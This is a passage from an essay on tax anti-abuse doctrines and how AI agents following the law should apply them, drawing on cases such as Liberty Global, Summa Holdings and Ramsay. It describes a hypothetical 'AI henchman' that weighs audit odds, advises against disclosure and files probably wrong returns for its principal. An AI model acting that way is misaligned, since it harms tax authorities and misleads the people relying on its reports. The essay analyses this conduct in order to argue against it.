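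A British court could probably also have decided *Liberty Global* for the government, by asking whether the legislature meant "earnings" to include sums that a group creates by exchanging paper between its own companies. The two methods would differ more over a case like the Dutch annuity that stopped three days before death. Parliament evidently thought interpretation would not catch everything, and in 2013 it enacted a general anti-avoidance rule against abusive tax arrangements. An agent working under British law must now apply that statute as well as the *Ramsay* approach.

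### Is abuse a limit inside a right or outside it?

Civil lawyers have debated the same question in terms of rights for more than a century. The French jurist Marcel Planiol argued that the phrase "abuse of rights" contradicts itself, because a right ends where abuse begins and a person who seems to abuse a right is acting without one. Another French jurist, Louis Josserand, answered that an act can fall within a particular right and still offend against the law as a whole, because the law grants rights for social purposes. German lawyers call two similar positions the internal and external theories. On the internal theory, every right contains its own limits. On the external theory, a right extends as far as the rule that grants it, and a separate norm, such as the German Civil Code's duty of good faith, stops the holder from using it.

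If the German starch exporter arranged the round trip through Switzerland, then under the internal theory it never had a right to its refund. Under the external theory, it had acquired the right but could not rely on it. EU law has elements of both. Advocate General Poiares Maduro, advising the court in *Halifax*, treated the prohibition of abuse as a principle for interpreting EU law. But in *Cussens* the court applied it as a general principle that needs no provision in national law, which sounds more like an external limit. Dutch fraus legis is also easier to understand this way, because judges are supposed to turn to it only when interpretation has failed.

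The answer affects what an agent can truthfully say when it signs a claim for its principal. If the limit is internal to the statute, the words "we are entitled to this refund" are false whenever the claim is abusive. If it is external, somebody could argue that the statement is true until an authority objects. That argument would help an EU trader little, because the court in *Halifax* required national courts to restore the position that would have existed without the abusive transactions, so the trader owes what it would have owed from the start.

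### A presumption that tax benefits need substance

In *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law* (2020), the American law professor Jonathan Choi offers a way to reconcile the two views. A substantive canon is a presumption judges use to read statutes, based on a legal value rather than on how people ordinarily use words. Under the rule of lenity, for example, courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Choi argues that doctrines such as economic substance are also substantive canons. Textualists accept other substantive canons, so they can accept these too.

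If he is right, a developer can tell an agent to apply anti-abuse doctrines without first deciding whether it should be a textualist or a purposivist, because even a textualist agent would need them to read tax statutes. Legislators who draft a deduction can also expect courts to keep applying the canons they have applied for decades.

One objection is that canons normally help a judge choose between possible meanings, whereas the majority in *Liberty Global* found no ambiguity in section 245A. But some canons are stronger. American courts, for instance, will not apply a federal statute abroad unless Congress has clearly indicated that it should apply there. The economic substance doctrine could work the same way, as a presumption that Congress does not reward economically empty transactions unless it says so.

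That fits Murphy's remark that Congress can explicitly grant such rewards. Eid also called the doctrine "a substantive canon", but one that applies only to words with an economic meaning. On this reading, the two judges disagree more about how strong the doctrine is and which parts of the code it covers than about what kind of rule it is.

### Are the doctrines law at all?

The argument about AI agents depends on the premise that these doctrines are part of the law. Philosophers disagree about what makes something law, but the two best-known accounts both support the premise.

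Legal positivists hold that law depends on social facts, such as legislation and court decisions, and not on whether it is morally good. H.L.A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that every legal system rests on a "rule of recognition", a shared practice among officials of treating certain sources as law. American officials treat statutes and precedents as such sources, and the economic substance doctrine appears in both, so for a positivist it is law for the same reason that section 245A is. Dutch courts have applied fraus legis for a century. A positivist need not decide whether these doctrines interpret statutes or override them, because either a canon of interpretation or an overriding rule can come from a recognized source.

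Joseph Raz took a stricter view in *The Authority of Law* (1979). He thought people must be able to identify the law without moral argument. A court can still use statutory purpose under this view if it finds that purpose in committee reports and the structure of an act, as Hand did. But if a judge had to decide whether a tax result was fair, Raz would say the judge was at least partly making new law. His account supports the distinction between statutory purpose and the wider spirit.

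Ronald Dworkin attacked positivism in *The Model of Rules* (1967), using a case that resembles the tax cases. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a young man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The will was valid, and New York's statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The state's highest court refused him the inheritance because nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin argued that this principle was already part of the law, although no legislature had enacted it. He wrote that a rule either applies or does not, whereas a principle has weight and other considerations can outweigh it.

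The anti-abuse doctrines work much like principles in this sense. A Dutch court let a life insurance sale stand despite its tax motive because parliament had deliberately exempted such sales, and that clear legislative choice outweighed the principle against abuse. Dworkin later argued in *Law's Empire* (1986) that judges find the law by constructing the interpretation that best justifies the legal record as a whole. On that account, there is little difference between interpreting a statute and overriding it, because a provision's literal meaning is only part of what a judge must interpret.

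Raz and Dworkin would still disagree about a new tax scheme when existing cases and statutes support arguments both for and against taxing it. Raz would say the law has not yet settled whether the company owes the tax, and a court will have to make law to decide. Dworkin would say the company already either owes the tax or doesn't, and the agent preparing its return should try to work out which.

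## What do the doctrines require before any court has ruled?

The doctrines usually require people to pay the tax that a court would find due, and not to claim an advantage that a court would refuse. They seldom forbid the transaction itself, which is the main qualification to the argument about AI agents. In the opening example of the circle of securities, the company breaks the law only when it claims the loss on its tax return.

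### Nullity and sanction

In *The Concept of Law*, Hart distinguished breaking a duty from failing to exercise a power. If the law requires two witnesses for a will and a man signs his alone, the will is void, but he has done nothing wrong. He has only failed to exercise his power to make a will, whereas a thief breaks a duty and faces a sanction. Hart rejected the view of some earlier theorists that invalidity is also a sanction, which they held because they thought every law was an order backed by a threat. He argued that if a legislature abolished the punishment for a crime, the rule would still set a standard of behavior, but if it abolished the invalidity of unwitnessed wills, no rule about witnesses would remain.

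The economic substance doctrine works mostly like the rule that a will needs witnesses. A company that trades securities in a circle to create a deductible loss fails to create one, just as a person who signs a will without witnesses fails to make a valid will. Neither act is wrong. Claiming the loss is more like using a will that one knows to be void to take possession of a house, so an agent can't justify the claim by comparing it to signing an invalid will.

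O'Keefe and colleagues discuss nullity as a way to police AI agents. Courts already let people escape contracts they signed because of a misrepresentation, and set aside unlawful decisions by government agencies. They suggest the law could similarly let a person cancel a disadvantageous contract that an AI henchman talked them into. They note that the law nullifies acts that are "normatively objectionable" as well as acts that break the law. So an agent can't conclude that a transaction was illegal just because a court refused to give effect to it, and needs to find a duty that somebody broke.

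### Planning, executing, claiming and disclosing

Project Soy, Liberty Global's scheme for avoiding American tax on the sale of its Belgian telecoms business, shows where that duty lies. The company and its advisers worked through at least sixteen versions of the plan during 2018. *US v Liberty Global Notice Amended Complaint* (2022), from the U.S. government's separate suit against the company for unpaid tax, describes how the accounting firm Deloitte helped through offices in the United States, Britain and Belgium. The government alleges that Liberty Global underpaid its tax, not that anyone broke the law by drawing up the plan.

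Planning is subject to some regulation. American advisers can owe penalties of their own for knowingly helping a client understate tax or making false statements about a scheme's tax benefits, and they have to report some types of scheme to the IRS. But an agent that explains how Project Soy would work, and why it would probably fail, breaks none of these rules.

Executing the plan was lawful too. Belgian company law allowed Telenet Group's restructuring, and the British parent acquired the stake in the holding company. The trial court disregarded the first three steps only for the purpose of calculating American tax, and nobody in Belgium had to reverse them.

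Tax law regulates the claim much more closely. A company must file a return and pay the correct amount, and an officer signs the return under penalty of perjury. Liberty Global's original return for 2018 claimed a deduction of about $360 million, and its amended return raised this to $2.4 billion. If the courts are right about the law, the amended return was wrong when the company filed it, more than six years before the appeals court ruled.

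Disclosure is a separate act with its own rules. In its amended return, the company stated that it considered the regulation invalid. ICIJ's *After a Deloitte client's $2.4 billion tax dodge faultered* (2024) quotes the trial judge as writing that the transaction's only substantial purpose appeared to be "tax evasion". The judge used the term loosely, since the case was a civil claim for a refund and the company had told the tax authority what it was doing. Disclosure cannot make a wrong deduction right, but it keeps the dispute one of avoidance rather than evasion and, in the United States, lowers the penalty.

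When the evaded rule is a prohibition, carrying out the scheme can itself be the breach, even if no one makes a claim. In the example used to explain the Spanish Civil Code, a landlord who disguises an excessive deposit as a loan breaks the deposit limit when he takes the money. An agent must therefore be careful about the claim when the evaded rule charges a tax or grants a benefit, but must not carry out the scheme at all when the rule forbids something.

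In practice a tax scheme is worth nothing unless the taxpayer claims the tax benefit. An agent that helps carry out Project Soy, knowing that the company will claim the deduction, is preparing a return that it should refuse to file. It would make more sense for the agent to raise the problem at the planning stage, before the company has paid any fees.

### Repayment and penalties

Under the EU principle, abuse leads to repayment. In *Emsland-Stärke*, the case about starch exports, the European Court of Justice did not regard this repayment as a penalty. In *Halifax*, the VAT case, it added that a penalty would need a clear and unambiguous legal basis. The court evidently did not think the general prohibition of abuse provided one.

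If a company whose tax scheme fails in court only has to pay the tax it owed anyway, it loses little by trying. A scheme that would save $10 million in tax and has a 30% chance of surviving in court has an expected gain of $3 million before fees and interest. Some legislatures have added penalties for this reason. In 2016, Britain enacted a penalty of 60% of the tax advantage for arrangements caught by its general anti-avoidance rule.

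Congress had already done something similar when it codified the economic substance doctrine in 2010. Under section 6662 of the Internal Revenue Code, a company that underpays because it claimed a benefit from a transaction without economic substance owes a penalty of 20% of the underpayment, or 40% if it did not adequately disclose the relevant facts on its return or in an attached statement. A company cannot get the lower rate by amending its return after the IRS has contacted it about an audit.

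For most other mistakes, a taxpayer can avoid the penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith, often by proving that it relied on a competent adviser. Section 6664 removes that defence for transactions without economic substance. Liability is strict, so the penalty applies even if the company's lawyers, or its AI agent, honestly and carefully concluded that the deduction was valid. Under Dutch law, by contrast, the tax authority generally cannot fine a taxpayer whose position was arguable when the return was filed, even if a court later rejects that position.

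The penalty can also depend on which doctrine the IRS uses to challenge a scheme, even when the tax recovered is the same. Section 6662 extends the penalty to any "similar rule of law", but in 2014 guidance the IRS said it would not seek this penalty if it relied only on other doctrines, such as substance over form or step transaction.

Some accounts of *Liberty Global* wrongly say that the court imposed a penalty. Proskauer's law-firm note *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* says the court "imposed a 40% penalty". The Tenth Circuit was deciding whether the company should get back money it had already paid, and it upheld the refusal of the deduction without mentioning any penalty. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) more carefully describes strict liability penalties as a risk that companies should now evaluate.

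The surrounding litigation does involve penalties. In its complaint, which Tax Notes' *Telecommunications Company Seeks $109 Million Tax Refund* (2020) reproduces, the company asked for the return of $104,487,574 in tax, $2,175,147 in penalties (about 2% of the tax) and $2,627,128 in interest. In the separate suit, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Denies $284 Million Tax Bill Tied to Deloitte* (2023), the government wants about $237 million in tax and a penalty of more than $47 million. That penalty is about 20% of the tax, half the rate in Proskauer's note.

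The American penalty supports the argument that AI agents must follow these doctrines. Hart pointed out that a fine and a tax can cost a person the same amount, but only the fine implies that the person has broken a duty. Congress called this charge a penalty and attached it to the underpayment of tax, so a company that traded securities in a circle and never claimed the loss would owe nothing under section 6662. Although a charge that falls equally on careful and careless taxpayers could look more like a price, a penalty without fault is at least consistent with the duty to pay the correct amount, because that duty never depended on being careful.

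### Predicting what a court would decide

An agent that has to prepare a return before any court has ruled needs some way to decide what the law is. O'Keefe and colleagues consider two options. The agent could rely on its own reading of the legal materials, but this might lead it to very unorthodox conclusions, and an agent that readily acted on them could threaten the stability of the legal system. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would probably rule and act accordingly. They present this as an option for further research and acknowledge its limits. For example, many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court.

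Under the prediction approach, an agent needs no special instruction to consider anti-abuse doctrines, because courts apply them and an agent that ignores them will predict badly. An agent that considered only mechanical compliance with the code, for example, would have predicted an easy win for Liberty Global. The approach also makes it less urgent to choose between textualism and purposivism, since the agent has to predict how judges will apply a provision, whichever method it prefers.

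The idea goes back to *The Path of the Law* (1897), in which the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about what courts will do to him. O'Keefe and colleagues compare their AI henchman to this bad man, but they also consider the same technique for a law-following agent. The henchman predicts what will happen to its principal, while the law-following agent predicts how a court would decide the legal question and treats the answer as binding even if nobody will ever bring the case. Hart called this kind of attitude the internal point of view, in which a person uses the rule to guide their own conduct and to judge other people's.

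The prediction must leave out some things that can change how a case ends. O'Keefe and colleagues say the agent should not count on bribing or intimidating judges or jurors, illegally hiding evidence, committing perjury, or persuading the president to grant a pardon. None of these seems to affect whether the conduct was legal. They compare the agent's task to that of an American federal court applying state law. When the state's decisions are inconclusive, the federal court predicts how the state's highest court would rule, but it would be improper to base that prediction on the fact that the deciding state judge takes bribes.

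*Liberty Global* suggests that an agent also shouldn't count on mistakes by either side, because they have no bearing on what a taxpayer owes. According to Proskauer, the government did not raise the economic substance doctrine until late in the proceedings. If its lawyers had not thought of it, Liberty Global might well have won, because the trial court had already rejected the Treasury's regulation. The company argued only that the doctrine was irrelevant, so when it claimed on appeal that it should get at least part of the deduction, the Tenth Circuit held that it had waived the point. An agent should predict how a court would rule if it knew the facts and had heard the relevant arguments.

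A plan must also survive every ground on which a court might reject it. The trial court did not rule on the government's alternative argument, which was based on the step transaction doctrine, and the appeal court did not decide whether the regulation was valid. Suppose an agent gave a plan a 60% chance of surviving the economic substance doctrine and, if it did, a 70% chance of surviving the step transaction doctrine. The plan's overall chance would be 42%, but an agent that stopped after the first doctrine would wrongly think the company was likely to win.

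The views of individual judges are a harder case. Only three of the twelve judges who considered Liberty Global's petition for a rehearing voted to grant it. That vote is evidence of how the Tenth Circuit understands the doctrine, and an agent advising a company there may surely use it. One historian thinks public anger about tax avoidance by bankers influenced the decision against Mrs Gregory, but it is less clear whether an agent in 1934 should have considered that anger. A sensible rule might be to count whatever a judge could give as a reason in a judgment, which would include the judges' known reading of a statute but not public anger.

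### How sure must an adviser be?

Human tax advisers have long worked with degrees of confidence. The American rules describe most of these in words, and practitioners attach rough percentages to them.

| Standard | Usual estimate of the chance of success | What it allows a paid tax preparer to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | about 20% | Take an ordinary position that the return discloses |
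| Substantial authority | about 40% | Take an ordinary position without disclosing it |
| More likely than not | over 50% | Take a position on a tax shelter |

A tax shelter here means any arrangement with a significant purpose of avoiding or evading federal income tax, so the circle of securities is one. The IRS has relaxed the standard for shelters somewhat by accepting substantial authority if the preparer also warns the client about penalties. Clients in large transactions often want more than the minimum, such as an opinion that the position "should" succeed, which lawyers usually take to mean at least a 70% chance.

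These standards concern only the merits. Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for people who practise before the IRS, bars advisers from considering, in written advice, the possibility that the IRS will not audit a return or will not notice an issue. The regulations on substantial authority contain a similar rule. A developer could reasonably start from these standards, because professionals already work under them and they are much more precise than an instruction to follow the law.

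They would not protect the client from the strict penalty, though. Even if an adviser sincerely and correctly believes that a deduction has a 70% chance of being upheld, the company will still owe the penalty if the court finds no economic substance. The company can't get a ruling from the IRS beforehand either, because the IRS announced in 2010 that it would not give taxpayers individual rulings on whether the doctrine is relevant to a transaction or whether a transaction meets the two conditions.

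### A plan with a 30% chance

Suppose a plan would save a company $10 million, this time measured in tax rather than the size of the loss. The agent thinks there is a 30% chance that a court would uphold the plan. The company does not intend to disclose it, so the penalty would be 40%. Suppose also that there are no fees or interest, and that an audit always leads to a correct court decision.

If an audit is certain, the company has a 30% chance of saving $10 million, which is worth $3 million, and a 70% chance of a $4 million penalty, which costs it $2.8 million. The tax it would pay after losing is not an extra cost, because it would have paid that tax without the plan. The expected gain is $0.2 million.

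Now suppose the chance of an audit is only 10%. The company has a 90% chance of keeping the $10 million unchallenged, which is worth $9 million. The 10% chance of an audit adds a tenth of the earlier figure, or $0.02 million, so the expected gain is now about $9 million.

The same calculation for plans with other chances in court gives these expected gains:

| Chance that a court would uphold the plan | Audit certain | 10% chance of audit |
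|---|---|---|
| 0% | –$4.0 million | $8.6 million |
| 30% | $0.2 million | $9.02 million |
| 60% | $4.4 million | $9.44 million |

With a 10% chance of audit, the law hardly affects the result. A plan certain to lose in court is worth $8.6 million, almost as much as one that would probably win. A henchman using the right-hand column would recommend all three plans and would have little reason to research the law. To deter it from the 30% plan by penalties alone, Congress would have to set the penalty at more than 13 times the unpaid tax.

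The henchman would also advise against disclosure. Disclosure would cut the penalty to 20%, but if it made an audit certain, the expected gain would fall from about $9 million to $1.6 million.

A law-following agent may not use the right-hand column, because the company owes the same tax whether or not anyone audits the return. O'Keefe and colleagues don't list audit odds among improper influences, but their reasoning applies to audit odds too. Escaping an audit affects what happens to the company but not whether its deduction was legal. An agent that counted those odds would be predicting that no court would hear the case, when it was supposed to predict what a court would decide.

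The middle column is not a sufficient guide either, even though it assumes that the company will always face a court. It shows a gain of only $0.2 million for a plan that the agent itself expects to fail. Going ahead for that gain would treat the penalty as the price of filing a return that is probably wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting a law-following agent take some legal risk, and an agent that acted only when certain would be useless in tax. But a human preparer would need more than a 30% chance of success for a tax shelter, and it is hard to see why an AI agent should be held to a lower standard.

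The agent should therefore decline to claim the deduction and tell the company why. If it had put the chance of winning at 60%, it could claim the deduction and disclose the facts. It should still warn the company that there is a 40% chance of losing and that, if the company loses, the agent's honest opinion would be no defence against a $2 million penalty.

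## Where does purpose stop being part of the law?

Anti-abuse doctrines take away only those advantages that a legislature did not mean to give. They also leave people free to choose between options that a statute really offers. They have little force in criminal law, because courts generally refuse to punish conduct that a statute's words don't cover. Beyond these limits, an agent may still have good reasons to refuse a task, but they must come from something other than the law's purpose.

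### When Congress wanted the form

In the 1970s many American investors cut their taxes with straddles, which are pairs of contracts that bet in opposite directions on the price of a commodity. When the price moved, one contract lost roughly what the other gained. The investor closed the losing contract in the first year, deducted the loss, and immediately bought a replacement to stay protected. The following year he closed the winning contract and paid tax at the much lower rate for long-term capital gains. Someone who lost $100,000 on one contract and gained $100,000 on the other broke even before fees but owed less tax.

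Congress stopped this in 1981, but only for new straddles, which left a huge backlog of older cases, including one that involved about 1,400 taxpayers. In 1984 Congress allowed losses on the older straddles, but only if the taxpayer had entered into them for profit. In 1986 it also allowed losses incurred in a trade or business, and it treated any loss a commodities dealer incurred in trading commodities as such a loss. The IRS still refused dealers' deductions if the straddles had no economic substance.

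The D.C. Circuit's *Terence J. Horn and Jean Horn v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1992) rejected that position. The Horns did not deny that their trades avoided all economic risk, and the court assumed that they were dealers. Judge Edwards could find no satisfactory explanation of what the rule for dealers was for if it did not allow these deductions. A congressional report had mentioned dealers who re-established the same position on the same day, which is typical of a tax straddle. He concluded that the sham transaction doctrine "cannot trump the plainly expressed intent of the legislature".

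On this reading, an agent that had learned to reject every transaction without economic substance would have denied the Horns a deduction that Congress had deliberately given them. But three other appeals courts had ruled for the IRS on the same provision, and Edwards admitted to "some trepidation" about disagreeing with them.

Congress also rewards activities that lose money before tax. Suppose a solar installation costs $1 million, will earn back $900,000 and brings a tax credit of $300,000. A company that builds it only for the credit is doing what Congress wanted. In *Sacks v. Commissioner* (1995), another appeals court considered tax benefits for alternative energy and warned that a government that treats such investments as shams "takes away with the executive hand what it gives with the legislative". The advocacy group Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026) cites the case in a brief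 to the Tax Court.

### The Benensons' retirement accounts

The question is harder when Congress has permitted every part of a plan but probably never thought about the combination. The Benenson family controlled Summa Holdings, the parent of a group of manufacturing companies. The family's plan combined two things Congress had created to reduce tax.

One was the domestic international sales corporation, or DISC, which encourages exports. An exporter pays commissions to a DISC and deducts them, and the DISC can pay the money to its shareholders as dividends without first paying corporate tax. The DISC does not need to do any real work for its commissions. The other was the Roth IRA, a retirement account whose owner contributes money that has already been taxed and owes no tax on the growth or on withdrawals in retirement. In 2008 nobody could contribute more than $5,000, and single people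 who earned over $116,000 could not contribute at all.

In 2001 the family's two sons each put $3,500 into a new Roth IRA. Each account then paid $1,500 for half the shares of a new DISC, which the accounts soon held through a holding company. Summa Holdings paid commissions to the DISC, which passed the money to the holding company. The holding company paid 33% tax and sent the rest to the two accounts. The family moved $5,182,314 out of Summa Holdings this way between 2002 and 2008, and by 2008 each account held more than $3 million. Both sons earned over $500,000 in 2008, so neither could have contributed anything directly to a Roth IRA that year.

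The IRS relied on substance over form to treat the commissions as dividends to Summa's main shareholders, followed by forbidden contributions to the sons' accounts. The Tax Court agreed, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed its decision in February 2017. Tax Notes' *Sixth Circuit Reverses Tax Court Decision on DISC Commissions* (2017) reproduces Judge Sutton's opinion.

Sutton pointed out that the tax code expressly provided for retirement accounts owning DISC shares and taxed the dividends on those shares, and that the family had paid this tax. The IRS could not object that the DISC was an empty company, because Congress had designed DISCs to be "all form and no substance". This is also the reasoning of *Horn*, but Sutton went further. When the government argued that nobody in Congress had intended the combined result, he replied that the government might well be right,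 but that this was still "a text-driven consequence" and Congress could change the law if it disliked the result.

This is hard to reconcile with *Liberty Global*, in which the Tenth Circuit applied the economic substance doctrine because the company had used the code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress did not intend. Mondaq's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* (2026) reports that one group supporting a rehearing cited *Summa Holdings* against the ruling. The Benensons' transactions took place before Congress codified the doctrine, but that explains only part of the difference.

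An agent might reconcile the two outcomes by asking whether Congress authorised the empty step. Congress had authorised commissions to a company that does nothing, but not for a group to create billions in earnings by exchanging paper between its own subsidiaries. Liberty Global could answer that the tax code also lets companies restructure and choose their legal form. The distinction is a reasonable guide, but neither court adopted it.

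### Choosing between options

The best-known statement of the right to choose comes from *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Duke of Westminster* (1936). The Duke signed deeds promising his gardener and other employees weekly payments for several years, whether or not they kept working for him. They stayed, on the understanding that they would claim only the part of their wages that the deeds did not cover. The Duke could deduct payments under a deed, but not his gardener's wages, from the income on which he owed surtax.

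The House of Lords allowed the deduction by four votes to one. The gardener had a legal right to the money even if he left, so the payments were not wages. Lord Tomlin said that everyone is entitled to arrange their affairs to owe less tax, and he rejected the idea that courts could ignore legal rights in favour of a transaction's supposed substance.

In *Ramsay* (1981) Lord Wilberforce accepted that courts must still respect genuine transactions, but he denied that the Duke's case forces them to consider each document in isolation. A court today would read the deeds together with the understanding about wages, ask what the deduction was for, and might well decide against the Duke. People in Britain may still choose a tax-free savings account over a taxable one. The general anti-avoidance rule of 2013 doesn't prevent that choice, because it applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably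 regard as a reasonable course of action.

American law protects similar choices. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance traces the principle to *United States v. Isham* (1873). The law then taxed cheques of $20 or more, and the U.S. Supreme Court imagined a man who avoided the tax by paying a $20 debt with two $10 cheques. The Court thought he was entirely within his rights. In a modern example, some businesses can use a form to choose whether federal tax law will treat them as corporations. The choice affects only tax, so it would make no sense to require a business purpose for it.

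The hard part is telling whether a statute offers the option that someone claims to have chosen. *Harty v. Commissioner*, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Harty v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2026) lists as pending in the Tax Court, depends on this question. When a buyer pays for property over several years, section 453 of the tax code normally spreads the tax on the seller's gain over those years. The seller can instead elect to pay all the tax at once.

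The *Harty* case concerns "monetized" instalment sales. In a typical one, the owner of land worth $5 million sells it to an intermediary, which promises to pay in thirty years and immediately resells the land to the real buyer for cash. A lender then lends the owner, say, $4.75 million. The owner now has most of the money but does not expect to pay tax on the gain for thirty years. According to Preng and colleagues, the IRS argues that the transactions in *Harty* were designed to delay the tax while still getting the seller the money right away, and it wants the 40% penalty.

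The Taxpayers Protection Alliance formally supports neither side, but its argument favours the taxpayers. It says the economic substance doctrine is never relevant to a choice among options the code allows, and it counts the timing of tax under section 453 as such a choice. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *NTUF to Tax Court* adds that it is "entirely appropriate" for people to make the most of incentives Congress created.

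Both groups are right about an ordinary seller who waits for the money. They disagree about whether section 453 offers the same choice to someone who has already received most of the price as a loan. The usual explanation for the instalment method is that people should not have to pay tax out of money they have not yet received. The code also treats a loan as payment if the seller pledges the buyer's promise as security for it. The Alliance thinks that where Congress has enacted a specific anti-abuse rule, courts should not add the general doctrine. The courts took the opposite view in the Dutch Spectacles case.

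The Alliance's evidence also supports its position less than the Alliance suggests. It cites a footnote in the House Budget Committee's report to show that the doctrine does not affect benefits that follow from the code's plain language. But the footnote protects benefits that are consistent with the code's provisions "and the purposes of such provisions". Mondaq quotes a similar condition from the Joint Committee on Taxation, which advises Congress. The committee wanted to protect tax-driven choices between "meaningful economic alternatives". An agent therefore can't show that its principal's choice is protected just by finding a provision that offers it. EU law similarly lets companies move to a low-tax country but not set up wholly artificial arrangements there.

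### Crimes

The argument from tax doctrines is weakest in criminal law, which is one of the areas where O'Keefe and colleagues think it matters most that AI agents follow the law. They say it is far more important for an AI agent to refrain from murder than from jaywalking, and that requiring it to obey every law may be too burdensome.

Under the principle of legality, the state may punish people only for acts that were already crimes when they committed them. In many legal systems, courts therefore may not extend a criminal statute by analogy, even to conduct that is just as harmful. The American rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute's meaning in the defendant's favor, serves a related aim.

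*McBoyle v. United States* (1931) shows how differently courts treat purpose in criminal law and tax law. A federal statute punished anyone who knowingly took a stolen motor vehicle across a state border. It listed cars, trucks and motorcycles, and then "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". McBoyle had a stolen aeroplane flown from Illinois to Oklahoma. The statute's purpose plainly extended to aeroplanes, and their omission looks like an oversight. Justice Holmes accepted that the legislature would very likely have used broader words if it had thought of aeroplanes. The Supreme Court still reversed the conviction, because people are entitled to fair warning in ordinary language and ordinary people did not call an aeroplane a vehicle.

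Four years later, the same court held that Mrs Gregory owed tax although she had met every term of a definition in the Revenue Act. If it had read the theft statute the same way, McBoyle would probably have gone to prison.

The difference is defensible, because a taxpayer who loses usually owes money that others in the same position also owe, while a convicted defendant may go to prison. Extending criminal statutes to fit their purpose also has a grim precedent. In 1935 Germany's Nazi government let courts punish acts that deserved it according to the "fundamental idea" of a criminal statute and "healthy popular feeling". The Allies repealed that law after the war.

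Judges also read criminal statutes in context, and sometimes this hurts the defendant. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a drug dealer with a gun in his glove compartment "carries" a firearm, partly because the statute was meant to persuade criminals to leave their guns at home. But people ordinarily speak of carrying things in a car, so the Court used purpose only to choose between two normal meanings. The Dutch court arguably used purpose to give a word a meaning it lacked when it taxed payments that stopped three days before death.

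A better reply is that some criminal statutes expressly forbid evasion. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and in the early 1980s some customers avoided the reports by splitting their cash into smaller amounts. Courts disagreed about whether this was a crime. In *United States v. Anzalone* (1985), a federal appeals court reversed a conviction because customers had no warning in the law that they could not split transactions. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to "structure" a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements (now section 5324 of title 31 of the United States Code).

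Even then the Supreme Court read the law cautiously. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000 and paid part of it with cheques, each for just under $10,000, that he bought from several banks. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) the Court reversed his conviction because the government had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. It added that it would have resolved any doubt about the statute's meaning in his favour. Congress removed the requirement to prove such knowledge later that year.

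This reply helps the argument about AI agents only a little. An agent that splits a $25,000 deposit into three so that the bank will not report it is committing or assisting a crime, but it could learn that from the letter of section 5324 alone. The history also suggests that avoiding a criminal rule is often lawful where the legislature has not written a clause like section 5324. The man with two $10 cheques and the customer with three small deposits do much the same thing, and the main legal difference is that Congress made the second a crime.

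Such clauses also create a practical problem, because the offence depends on someone's purpose. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every Friday because that is what the shop takes has done nothing wrong. An agent that makes the deposits needs to know why its user wants them to be that size. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how courts should apply mental states to AI agents themselves, and expect that negligence may be harder to establish than intent.

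In criminal law, an agent that follows only the letter of the law comes much closer to full compliance than it would in tax. The gap between wording and purpose is small for the central crimes, since few plans would defeat the purpose of the law against murder without also breaking its wording. It is even smaller in basic tort law, because a duty to take reasonable care has hardly any technical wording to exploit. The gap matters more for newer and more detailed offences, such as those involving computers and financial markets, where AI agents will do much of their work.

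### Rules that bind the government

Constitutional law, which O'Keefe and colleagues also put first, suits the argument much better. The principle of legality protects individuals from the state, so officials cannot use it to escape limits on their own power.

The Fifteenth Amendment forbids American states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Oklahoma once imposed a literacy test but exempted people whose ancestors could vote in 1866, which in practice meant white people. After the Supreme Court struck this down in 1915, the state automatically kept on the register everyone who had voted in 1914 under the old rules. Nearly everyone else had twelve days to register or lost the vote permanently. Although the new law did not mention race, the Court held it void too in *Lane v. Wilson* (1939), because the amendment forbids "sophisticated as well as simple-minded modes of discrimination".

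An AI agent in a registration office could not have defended that law by saying that its text treated everyone alike. The Court looked beyond the law's wording to protect the amendment's purpose, much as courts do in tax cases, and the agent's mistake would have denied people their vote. The argument for agents that act for a government is therefore strong in one half of the core that O'Keefe and colleagues describe and weak in the other.

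### When the sources don't settle the purpose

Even where purpose counts, the legal sources may support only a narrow version of it. In *Summa Holdings*, the IRS argued that the contribution limits showed Congress had meant Roth IRAs only for people with low or middle incomes. Sutton doubted this, according to Tax Notes. The government had no data to support the claim, and in 2005 Congress had let owners of traditional retirement accounts, which people of any income can pay into, move any amount into Roth accounts. Congress seems to have wanted to limit direct annual contributions without objecting to rich people having large Roth accounts.

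Sutton also criticised purposes that are too general. If the purpose of the tax code is to raise revenue, every deduction defeats it. The Supreme Court similarly observed in *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987) that "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs". A limit or exception may be part of the bargain that got the statute passed.

An agent can guard against these mistakes by asking what it could cite for a law's purpose. Judge Hand could cite the 1924 committee reports for the purpose of the reorganization rule. An agent that can say only that Congress would have disliked a plan is probably relying on its own opinion or the wider spirit of the law. It may be right that wealthy families should not shelter millions in retirement accounts, but that view of tax policy is not a legal reason to refuse to help the Benensons.

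An agent could still have reasons outside the law to refuse a plan. A company can tell its agent to avoid any plan the company would be embarrassed to explain in public, and a developer can train an agent to weigh the interests of people outside the conversation. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) shows why a developer may need to do this. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a woman's licence plate because an acquaintance had offered him about $5,000. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the federal computer crime statute, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he misused it.

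Suppose an employee asks an AI agent with access to customer records for his former partner's new address. After *Van Buren*, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably does not forbid the search. Privacy or stalking laws may forbid it, depending on the jurisdiction and what the agent knows. If none applies, an instruction to follow the law gives the agent no ground for refusing, so the employer or the developer has to supply one. The agent should then tell the employee that it won't help because the search could endanger her, and not claim that the search is illegal.

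## Do the doctrines answer the rule-of-law objection, and does machine-scale loophole search change the answer?

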